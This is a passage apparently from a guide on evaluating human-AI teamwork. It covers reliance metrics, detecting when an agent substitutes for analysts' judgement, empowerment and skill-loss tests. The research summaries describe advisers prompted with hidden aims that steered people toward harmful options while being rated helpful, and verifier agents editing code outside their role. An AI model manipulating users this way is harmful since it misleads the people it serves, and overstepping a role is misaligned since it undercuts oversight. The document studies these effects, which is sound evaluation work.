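With agent A, the analysts initially got 46 claims wrong that the agent got right, and they switched to its answer on 42 of them (91%). They initially got 18 claims right that the agent got wrong, and kept their answer on only two (11%). Including the 122 claims that both got right, the analysts made 122 + 42 + 2 = 166 correct decisions.

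With agent B, they adopted 36 of 40 right answers (90%) and resisted 18 of 24 wrong ones (75%). They also found the right answer to two claims that they and the agent had both got wrong, perhaps because they rechecked the file after reading the agent's reasons. The total is 116 + 36 + 18 + 2 = 172.

The adoption rates are almost the same, and someone who looked only at those would think both teams worked well. But when agent A's analysts disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 91% of the time if it was right and 89% of the time if it was wrong. They would have done about as well by following it in nine disagreements out of ten, chosen at random. Agent B's analysts switched 90% of the time when it was right and 25% when it was wrong. An evaluator can express the difference in one number:

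Discrimination = adoption rate + resistance rate − 1

This comes to 0.02 for agent A's team and 0.65 for agent B's. People score about zero if they cannot tell good advice from bad, no matter how much they accept, and 1 if they always can.

An insurer that took agreement as a sign of good teamwork would pick agent A, the wrong one, because the final decision matched A's recommendation on 194 claims and agent B's on 176. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 experiments reported agreement. Ten used an older approach that, in their table, counts every correct final decision as appropriate reliance. For the insurer, that measure would equal the team's accuracy, which was 83% with A and 86% with B.

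The resistance rate is harder to measure precisely because a good agent gives people few wrong answers to resist. If the claims are independent, a result of 2 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 35%, and a result of 18 out of 24 with a true rate of about 53% to 90%. These ranges don't overlap, so the results are enough to distinguish the two teams. The insurer would need about 560 claims in all to observe 50 that agent A gets wrong.

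Both rates assume that there is a correct answer, which many tasks don't have. They also need adapting when the answer is an amount. Researchers then often use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (agent's estimate − first estimate)

If an analyst first estimates a repair at $4,000, the agent suggests $6,000, and she settles on $5,500, the weight she gave the agent's advice is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. If the repair costs $5,000, she moved too far, because a weight of 0.5 would have given the correct estimate.

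### Why the first answer matters

Without the analysts' first answers, the insurer would know only that agent A's team was right on 164 of the 168 claims the agent got right, and on two of the 32 it got wrong. It would not know that the analysts had already answered 122 of those 164 claims correctly. It also would not know that the agent misled nobody on 14 of the 30 claims that both it and the team got wrong, because the analysts had already made the same mistake on their own.

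In 20 of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice. This step may itself change what people do, because studying the case first could make them better at resisting a wrong answer from the agent. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", meaning procedures that make people think before they accept advice, among the measures that have improved reliance.

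Recording an answer might also make people reluctant to give it up. This may be why the clinicians in the knee-scan study, who made their own diagnosis first, so often kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's correct one. An analyst who sees the agent's recommendation as soon as she opens a file has no earlier answer to defend.

The insurer can test for this by randomly choosing half of its analysts to record an answer before seeing the agent's recommendation, while the other half see it from the start. It can then compare the groups' final accuracy and how often they accept the agent's right and wrong answers. If the groups differ, the two rates partly reflect the test procedure and may not hold in normal work.

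The answers of analysts who work alone on the same claims can substitute for first answers. Suppose 80% of these analysts decide a claim correctly, compared with 40% of those who see the agent's wrong recommendation. The recommendation has then misled about half of the analysts who would have been right without it. The insurer could not use this group estimate to identify which analysts were misled.

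### High ratings for bad advice

User satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent's advice is good. In an experiment with 233 people, Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some participants an AI adviser with a hidden aim (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 14, 2026).

Each participant worked through three imaginary situations. Some had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others had to respond to low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap device with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options before and after exchanging at least ten turns with an adviser.

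All three advisers used the language model GPT-4o. The first was neutral and had instructions to serve the user. The second was misaligned and would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim as the second, plus a list of manipulation tactics.

In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either misaligned adviser and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60% of cases with the misaligned advisers and roughly a third with the neutral one. The 2025 version gives this last figure as both 28% and 36%. The list of tactics made no reliable difference.

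According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version found that misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by 5 to 8. If 30% of people would have preferred a worse option anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises the share to 68%, which is about 2.3 times as many people, not five times.

Most people still called these advisers helpful. The last two columns give the share who mentioned signs of a hidden motive in their comments.

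| Adviser | Helpful, financial | Helpful, emotional | Suspicious, financial | Suspicious, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Misaligned | 86.8% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Misaligned, with tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The adviser with tactics scored clearly lower than the neutral one in the financial situations, so the ratings were of some use. But a company that tested only that adviser would see that 79% of users found it helpful, and might be satisfied with it. More people may have been suspicious than the table suggests, since nobody asked them about hidden motives. The choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had a profile of each participant's personality, so the effect on real purchases could be smaller.

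People's choice of teammate is also a poor measure of performance. In Hanabi, the team's score only weakly predicted how people rated an agent. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people compared pairs of AI partners in a game of collecting targets, and neither their own score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect on which partner they preferred. They favoured agents whose scores were close to theirs, and they disliked an agent more when it outscored them than when it scored less. A developer who relied on preferences alone might therefore make an agent more popular by having it do less.

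Evaluators should still collect ratings, because people may stop using an agent they dislike. They can report the ratings next to the adoption and resistance rates, and look into any agent that does well on the ratings but badly on the rates, or the reverse.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Developers often have an agent explain its answers so that people will notice when it is wrong. In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right.

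*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an online experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The paper distinguishes between the loss from following an AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. Because participants lost little by following the AI too often or too seldom, the paper suggests designing explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail.

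*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the same trade-off between the two rates. Explanations that included examples raised the adoption rate by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations based only on features of the case. The same explanations lowered the resistance rate by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Both ranges are wide, so either effect could be small.

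More recent results are similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

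If an agent is usually right, simply persuading people to follow it can produce such a gain. Suppose explanations convinced agent A's analysts to follow it in every disagreement. Correct decisions would rise from 166 to 168, while the resistance rate would fall from 11% to zero. The insurer would see higher accuracy and might not notice that its analysts had stopped catching the agent's errors.

Looking at the evidence may work better than reading an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the explanations more said they relied more on the AI, while people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence. An insurer could test the idea by giving some analysts a written explanation and others a link to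 the scanned passage behind each entry.

Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or examples as having no effect on appropriate reliance. This could happen if the explanations lead people to accept more of the AI's correct advice but also reject less of its incorrect advice. They report improvements from second opinions and from one type of explanation based on deduction. They also list displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect, but cite only one study. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, so professionals may respond differently.

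A confidence display can help only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose agent A reports low confidence on 12 of the 18 claims that only the analyst gets right, and on 8 of the 46 that only the agent gets right. Analysts who keep their own answer when the agent disagrees with low confidence, and follow the agent in all other disagreements, would decide 122 + 12 + 38 = 172 claims correctly, as many as agent B's team. If the agent instead reported low confidence on only 3 of the 18, the same analysts would decide 163 correctly, three fewer than without the display.

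Before building the display, the insurer can use past claims to check whether the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones in disagreements. If it does, the next step is a trial in which half the analysts see the display. The insurer should compare both rates between the two groups, because an average could hide a fall in resistance.

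## Telling support from substitution

The adoption and resistance rates show whether analysts follow an agent in the right cases, but they only work for questions that have a right answer, and many of an analyst's decisions don't have one. If a policy covers "reasonable" temporary accommodation, one analyst may allow a family four weeks in a hotel and an equally good one may allow six. If everyone in the office starts allowing four weeks because the agent suggests it, nobody has made a mistake, but the analysts may no longer be making the decision.

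### Two questions an evaluator can test

An agent supports a person when it helps them do their part of the work and the result still depends on them. It substitutes for the person when it does or decides that part, so that the result no longer depends on them. An evaluator can test this by asking whether the result would change if a different competent person took their place, and whether it would change if the agent favored a different option.

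Suppose the insurer picks 100 closed claims, each of which raises a question with two defensible answers. Two experienced analysts, each working alone, give the same answer on 60 of them. With the agent, they agree on 95. The agent may have helped by finding a clause that settles the question, or both analysts may have accepted whatever it suggested. To find out, the insurer gives the same claims to similar analysts with a version of the agent that argues for the opposite answer. If 90 of the 100 answers change, the analysts were following the agent, but if only eight change, they were relying on the evidence.

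How often analysts agree means little unless it is compared with how often they agree when working unaided. Competent people should agree when a claim has one clear answer, so the test needs claims on which they sometimes differ. Analysts and language models also don't always give the same answer twice, so the evaluator should repeat some claims with nothing changed and pay attention only to differences larger than those between the repeats.

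An insurer shouldn't randomly reverse which way the agent leans on live claims, because real customers' settlements would then depend on chance. Using closed claims avoids this, and the insurer can tell the analysts about the reversals afterwards.

### Delegation people choose and substitution nobody notices

Substitution isn't always a fault. Few insurers would mind if the agent extracted every date and the analysts never did it again. It matters more whether the analyst chose to hand over that task and whether anyone relies on the analyst having done it.

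A person has chosen to delegate if they know which part of the work the agent does, could have kept that part for themselves, and understand the result well enough to answer for it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of someone who hands data analysis to an agent. That person needs to understand which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced.

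Choosing to delegate is reasonable when the agent does that part of the work at least as well as the person, when errors do little harm or someone catches them later, and when no law or professional rule requires a person's judgement. If an analyst knowingly lets the agent refuse claims that a person has to decide, the insurer can't accept that, even though the analyst chose to delegate. People who delegate may also lose their skill at the work, and the loss becomes visible only when the agent is gone.

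Unnoticed substitution is harmless where nobody depends on the person's judgement, as with the order of paragraphs in a letter. It is a problem when a signature is supposed to mean that someone considered the case. A supervisor who sees an analyst's name under the agent's recommendation counts two opinions where there was only one, and may therefore drop another check.

People who delegate on purpose can still hand over too much. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted a less complete result so that they could break the task down and check the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so those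 least able to do the work may have delegated the most, which could partly explain the invalid solutions.

### Gains the agent could not supply alone

If a team solves problems that the agent can't solve by itself, the people in it can't simply be copying the agent's answers. Riedl and Weidmann use this test in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. The November 2026 version analyses data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 covering maths, physics and moral reasoning. They worked alone first and then in conversation with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

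Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Llama therefore improved people's answers even though it did worse alone than the typical person. The gap between the two models shrank from 32 points when they worked alone to about six when they worked with people.

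The analysis gives each person two abilities, using a kind of model that psychologists developed for exams. In simplified form:

Alone: log-odds of a right answer = solo ability − difficulty of the question

With AI: log-odds of a right answer = collaborative ability − difficulty of the question

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of being right, and log-odds of 1 to a 73% chance. The version with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI was much better than the version with one ability at predicting answers it had not been fitted to. The two abilities correlated at 0.34, or at 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, because their solo ability could be estimated more precisely. The best people working alone were therefore likely, but not certain, to be the best with AI.

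By these estimates, the AI took over part of what skilled people used to contribute. The variance in ability between people shrank by 59%, and a given advantage in solo ability was worth less than half as much with AI as without it. But people still differed, and much of the remaining difference came from a separate skill at working with AI. If the AI had simply replaced people, everyone who used the same model would have scored about the same.

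Part of the skill of working with AI seems to be working out what the AI knows. People whose messages showed more signs of doing this did better with AI, but no better alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Language models scored the skill from the same kind of messages that the AI was answering, and a clearly written question gets a better answer whether or not the writer was thinking about what the AI knows.

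The strongest evidence against copying comes from questions the AI could not solve alone. People improved on these by 0.80 in log-odds (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01), which would raise a 30% chance of being right alone to about 49%. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong, teams also did 4.6 percentage points (0.9 to 8.1) better than they would have by always following the more accurate partner.

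A model that usually fails a question may occasionally get it right, and a person who copies that answer will appear to have contributed something. An evaluator who uses this test should therefore run the agent on each question many times before concluding that the agent can't solve it. Practice could also explain the result, since everyone worked alone first, but this is less likely because a further analysis that allowed for learning and tiredness gave similar results. Both models are old, and current ones would fail far fewer of these questions, so a new trial would need harder ones.

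Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In that experiment, 1,621 people judged whether reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They saw the AI's answer and an explanation but could not ask it anything. Teams did worse than unaided people on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong. Almost all the teams' gains came from following the AI when it was right.

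People in that experiment also varied nearly as much in how readily they followed the AI as in their own judgement. Someone who usually follows will do well with an accurate AI and badly with a poor one, so the team's score is a poor measure of teamwork. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a wider set, the finding that teams beat their better member held for the reviews but not for the logic questions.

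The obvious explanation for the contrast is that only one experiment let people converse with the AI. But the experiments also used different questions, people and AI systems, so a proper test would randomly assign people to either converse with a model or receive a fixed answer from the same model.

The insurer can apply the test to the claims it has already counted. On the claims agent A got wrong, its analysts had 18 right answers before seeing its advice and two after. On the claims agent B got wrong, its analysts dropped only from 24 to 20. Most of the overall gain for agent B's analysts came from choosing well between their own answer and the agent's, which is useful but is not joint problem-solving.

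### Reversing the agent's lean

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026, Anthropic researchers Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the second question directly in a trial. They asked 50 people with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms and wanted to know whether to extend it to all farms or stop it. The analysts worked for about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

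On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices on which competent people might differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
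| Which farms the result should cover | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight them | By how much they produce | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Stop it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. The agent did not deceive anyone about the facts, unlike an adviser that recommends a product with hidden fees.

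Because the coin decides the lean, the evaluator can measure its effect without knowing which option is better:

Effect of the lean = share who choose option A when the agent favours A − share who choose option A when it favours B

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and the agent's lean had an effect of 72 percentage points. Both figures would result if the agent settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the other 28% independently, because half of those 28% would match the agent's lean by chance, bringing the total to 86%.

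The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly chosen leans on the earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that steering the choice of measure and method can considerably influence the conclusion.

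KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, describes how this happened. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option. But even among analysts who did have a view, 60% switched when the agent disagreed.

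#### Who got the credit

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, but did not know that they would probably have chosen the opposite if the coin had landed differently.

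People misjudge what influences their decisions even without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement. An evaluator therefore can't detect substitution by asking people whether they made the decision themselves.

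#### Better work and less independent judgement

The agent also seems to have made the analyses much better. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If people were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, some of this difference may reflect who was in each group, but the difference is large.

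The agent took over most of the judgement calls in this trial, but an evaluator who measured only quality and speed would have reported just a large augmentation. An agent can support a person and substitute for them in the same hour of work, by helping them write correct code while deciding what the code should measure. Evaluators therefore have to distinguish support from substitution for a particular part of the job, not for the agent as a whole.

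#### How far the result applies

The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which agents at work usually don't have. But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. In a separate check, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts who use the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and wrongly think they had reached it independently.

The analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. People who know a field well may have firmer views. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people could have missed a moderate difference. The trial also covered only one task, with artificial data. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

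Another objection is that the analysts did nothing wrong. Both options were defensible, so taking a reasonable suggestion saved time without reducing accuracy, and people often do the same when a colleague speaks first. The trial had no condition in which a human colleague argued for one side, so it can't show whether an agent is more persuasive than a person. The objection is sound for an analyst who wants a defensible answer quickly, but not for an organisation that asks for the analyst's recommendation because it wants a second judgement.

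To detect an effect of 20 percentage points, the insurer would need about 100 independent decisions with each lean, and more if each analyst makes several. It can then change the agent and measure again. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for every option or ask for the person's own view first. If either change works, the effect of the lean should fall while the quality of the analyses stays the same.

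### Recording who did what

Substitution is sometimes visible without an experiment, because the person hardly did anything. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied people who tried to reproduce published research by running the original code. The best agents already scored close to 100% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of work, so the researchers wanted to know how much agents help a person do it.

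Five of the paper's authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each made five attempts with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without AI. The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 reached the three-hour limit, while none with the agent did.

According to the evaluators' records of each session, the agent did all the work except starting the software in 19 of the 25 joint attempts. In the other six, people mostly made small suggestions or answered questions. One run needed a substantial explanation of the task at the start, and in another a person had to redirect the agent after it made major errors.

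The halved working time mainly measures how fast the agent works alone. The delegation was deliberate, since the instructions told the agent to work by itself and ask for help only after failing at a problem two or three times. The study did not test the agent alone on the same papers, which would have shown how many of the six attempts needed a person. The researchers also had no verified answers, so they could not check whether people had let errors through in the other 19.

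This kind of count can also understate a person's contribution. If someone does nothing in 19 sessions and rescues the other six, they do a small share of the work, but nearly a quarter of the results depend on them. An insurer should therefore record what would have happened without each intervention, for example by letting a copy of the agent continue alone from the same point.

#### Roles that the software enforces

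*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) makes it harder for one partner to take over another's part by giving each access only to the files and tools for its own role. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit files. An executor edits the files but sees only a summary of the requirements. A verifier checks the executor's work against the requirements and passes or fails it.

Developers usually just tell each agent what its role is. Kim and colleagues compared this with enforcing the roles in software, and the pass rates of the AI teams did not differ significantly. But verifiers that were only told their role tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times when the software enforced the roles. So a team can get a similar score whether its verifier checks the work or redoes it.

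The benchmark also measures a role's contribution by removing it. In one set of 155 tasks, teams scored 5.5 points higher on average without the verifier, because it sometimes spoiled work that was nearly right. The insurer can test the analyst's approval the same way. Replacing it with automatic approval would raise the number of correct claims from 166 to 168 for agent A's team and lower it from 172 to 156 for agent B's.

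Eighteen people took part in a pilot study with the same tasks and roles. They completed 40 sessions, alone, with two agents or in groups of three people:

| | One person alone | One person and two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of recorded actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |

In the sessions with agents, people often did little more than approve the work and submit it. They approved it in 16 of the 17 sessions. The work met only 79% of the automatic checks on average, but a few very bad results could have pulled that average down, so we can't tell from it how many of the approvals were wrong.

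The pilot was small, and participants picked their own tasks and roles, so people who wanted an easy session may have ended up with agents. Sessions can also be short because there was little left to do. An insurer can get a clearer answer by timing how long a careful analyst needs just to read a file. If that takes four minutes and most approvals come after 40 seconds, analysts are approving most files without reading them in full.

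### Why shares from chat logs are weak evidence

AI companies can classify millions of conversations for far less money than a trial costs. The first Anthropic Economic Index, published in February 2025, classified 57% of conversations with Claude as augmentation and 43% as automation. Conversations counted as augmentation if people refined a task step by step, learned something or had their work checked, and as automation if they mostly handed the task over.

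These categories describe the form of a conversation, not who determined the result. If an analyst in the farming trial discussed the data with Claude Code for an hour, the conversation would probably count as augmentation, even though a coin toss had decided most of the choices. The conversation in which the architect had Claude produce a floor plan might count as automation, because the chat log doesn't show that the architect then rebuilt the plan in other software.

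A percentage of conversations also gives every conversation the same weight. If a person automates 50 routine letters in separate conversations and spends one long conversation on whether to close a factory, the factory decision counts as only one conversation in 51. The log has no comparison, so it can't show what the person would have done alone or with an agent that gave different advice.

In a later study of its coding tool, Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That may fairly describe who writes which messages, but an agent that chooses the method can control the outcome, even when a person sets the goal. In the farming trial, decisions about how to measure productivity and which method to use largely predicted the recommendation.

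Logs are still useful for choosing what to test. If an insurer finds from its logs that analysts never question the agent's choice of comparable claims, it can start by testing that choice, reversing the direction in which the agent leans.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a mathematical measure of how far someone's actions can still change what happens. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 for artificial agents, and later researchers applied it to the person whom an agent assists:

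Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the person's action and S is the state of the work afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the amount that the result reveals about which action the person took, measured in bits. The maximum is taken over all the ways in which the person might choose among their actions. If every action reliably leads to one result, the formula becomes simple:

Empowerment = log₂(number of different results the person can bring about)

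An analyst who can pay a claim, refuse it, ask for more documents or send a surveyor has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the agent pays the claim before she can act, only one result is possible and her empowerment is zero. If she can only pay or refuse, her empowerment is 1 bit, and it falls to about 0.5 bits if the software randomly reverses 11% of her decisions.

Empowerment appeals to developers because an assistant can increase it without knowing the person's goal. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) used a simplified version of the measure to train an assistant that helped people land a simulated spacecraft. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models, training an assistant that suggests code while a person is programming. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts and to stop where the person has a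 real choice to make.

Eighteen people tried both this assistant and a conventional one, and 14 (78%) preferred this one. If people had no preference, a result at least that good would occur about 1.5% of the time. This assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. In tests with simulated programmers, the success rate on hard problems was almost three times as high with this assistant as with one that had learned by imitating example code.

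The experiment suggests that an assistant can help more while doing less. However, preferences and acceptance rates don't prove that an assistant supports people, and simulated programmers may leave different gaps for it to fill than real ones would. The method also depends on what is predictable to the model. The agent in the farming trial chose the same options in 91% of runs when nobody told it what to favour. An assistant built on such a model might treat those judgement calls as routine and make them itself.

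Helping one person can also take control away from another. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner put two simulated people and an assistant in a small grid world. Assistants that maximised one person's empowerment sometimes reduced the other's influence and rewards. Maximising both people's empowerment reduced the problem, but the person the assistant was meant to help then did less well. A claims agent might have a similar effect if it reserved all of next week's surveyor appointments for its own analyst.

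The main limitation for evaluators is that empowerment measures what people could do, not what they do. The analysts in the farming trial could choose either option on every decision, so their empowerment was as high as the task allowed, but the agent still determined most of their choices. Evaluators can use the measure to detect an agent that takes control away from people, for example by acting before they can respond or by hiding the option to refuse, but not to detect when people have stopped using the control they have.

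### Matching results to a verdict

The table combines the tests for one part of the insurer's work, such as choosing how long to pay for a hotel. "Often" and "seldom" are relative to how much answers vary when the insurer repeats claims with nothing changed.

| Do results differ between analysts who use the agent? | Do they change when the agent's lean is reversed? | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
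| Often | Seldom | The team does better than unaided analysts, including on claims the agent gets wrong alone | Support |
| Often | Often | Analysts can say where they followed the agent | Shared decision; the insurer should not count it as two independent opinions |
| Seldom | Often | Analysts said beforehand that they would leave this part to the agent | Chosen delegation; acceptable if the agent is accurate enough and no rule requires a person's judgement |
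| Seldom | Often | Analysts describe the decision as their own | Unnoticed substitution; acceptable only where nobody relies on their judgement |
| Seldom | Often | Analysts have no practical way to change the result | Substitution by design; restore their control or stop asking them to sign |
| Seldom | Seldom | Unaided analysts disagree with one another | Probably support; check which fact or passage from the agent settled the question |
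| Seldom | Seldom | Unaided analysts agree as well | No verdict; the claims have one clear answer, so test others |

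## Taking the agent away

In a withdrawal test, the evaluator takes the agent away and measures how well an analyst does the part of her job that she usually leaves to it. The test shows whether she has got worse at that part, or never learned it.

### How a withdrawal test works

The evaluator first tests everyone without the agent, then randomly assigns half to work with it and half without it. Both groups then take one test without the agent immediately afterwards and another after a delay. Each test needs new cases of similar difficulty, so that nobody can rely on remembered answers.

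Suppose the insurer does this with 60 newly hired analysts. They handle claims for three months, take the first test, do other work for six weeks and take the second. These are invented percentages of correct decisions:

| | Before | During the three months | Immediately after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who had the agent | 60% | 84% | 64% | 66% |
| Analysts who did not | 60% | 68% | 72% | 70% |

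The drop from 84% to 64% shows only how much the analysts' results depended on the agent. It doesn't show that they lost any skill, and in fact they did slightly better than at the start. But the other group improved by 12 points through practice alone, so the agent seems to have held back learning:

Effect on learning = (after − before, with the agent) − (after − before, without it) = (64 − 60) − (72 − 60) = −8 points

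Six weeks later the gap is only four points. Part of the first gap was therefore temporary, perhaps because the analysts were out of the habit of reading whole files.

These beginners learned less than they could have. To show that an agent makes people lose a skill, the insurer would have to test experienced analysts and find that their unaided scores fell while a comparison group's did not.

### Practice, selection and motivation

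*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes a short version of this test with 124 people. Participants used five clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. Those with access could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal one object's position. The researchers randomly varied the size of that fraction.

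Practice had a large effect. The 75 people who never asked for help placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute at the start and 3.86 at the end. People who did ask ended at 3.42, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles harder. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer. Speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This is weak evidence of harm, since chance would produce a gap as large as the one between no AI and cheap help about one time in five.

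Low motivation can also reduce scores once the agent is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which those who had used AI for tasks such as maths and reading did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Someone who gives up may still have the skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) warns that a drop right after withdrawal may reflect motivation or adjustment to the new conditions. The insurer can pay for correct answers in the test and count the claims that people skip.

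A delayed test helps distinguish a brief slump from a lasting difference. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI and then answered questions about the work. Those with AI wrote better code but scored 41% on the questions, compared with 53% for the others, and the gap was the same 48 hours later. By contrast, *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an earlier study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which an AI code generator helped during practice but made no significant overall difference to test scores immediately afterwards or a week later.

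### Students and programmers who learned less

The best-known withdrawal study took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, journal version 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some students a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 for maths practice, others a version with safeguards, and a third group no AI. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

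The standard chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the group without AI on an exam where AI was not allowed. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the other version, which gave hints and withheld the answer, raised practice marks by 127%, and that its users did about as well in the exam as the group without AI. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

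In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for the others (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them.

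Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
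| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the last three rows learned about as much as the group without AI, or more. But those rows contain very few people, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions. Everyone also had instructions to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, which gave AI users little reason to stop and learn. There was no delayed test.

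In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so even after a warning. This can hide a real difference between the groups. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

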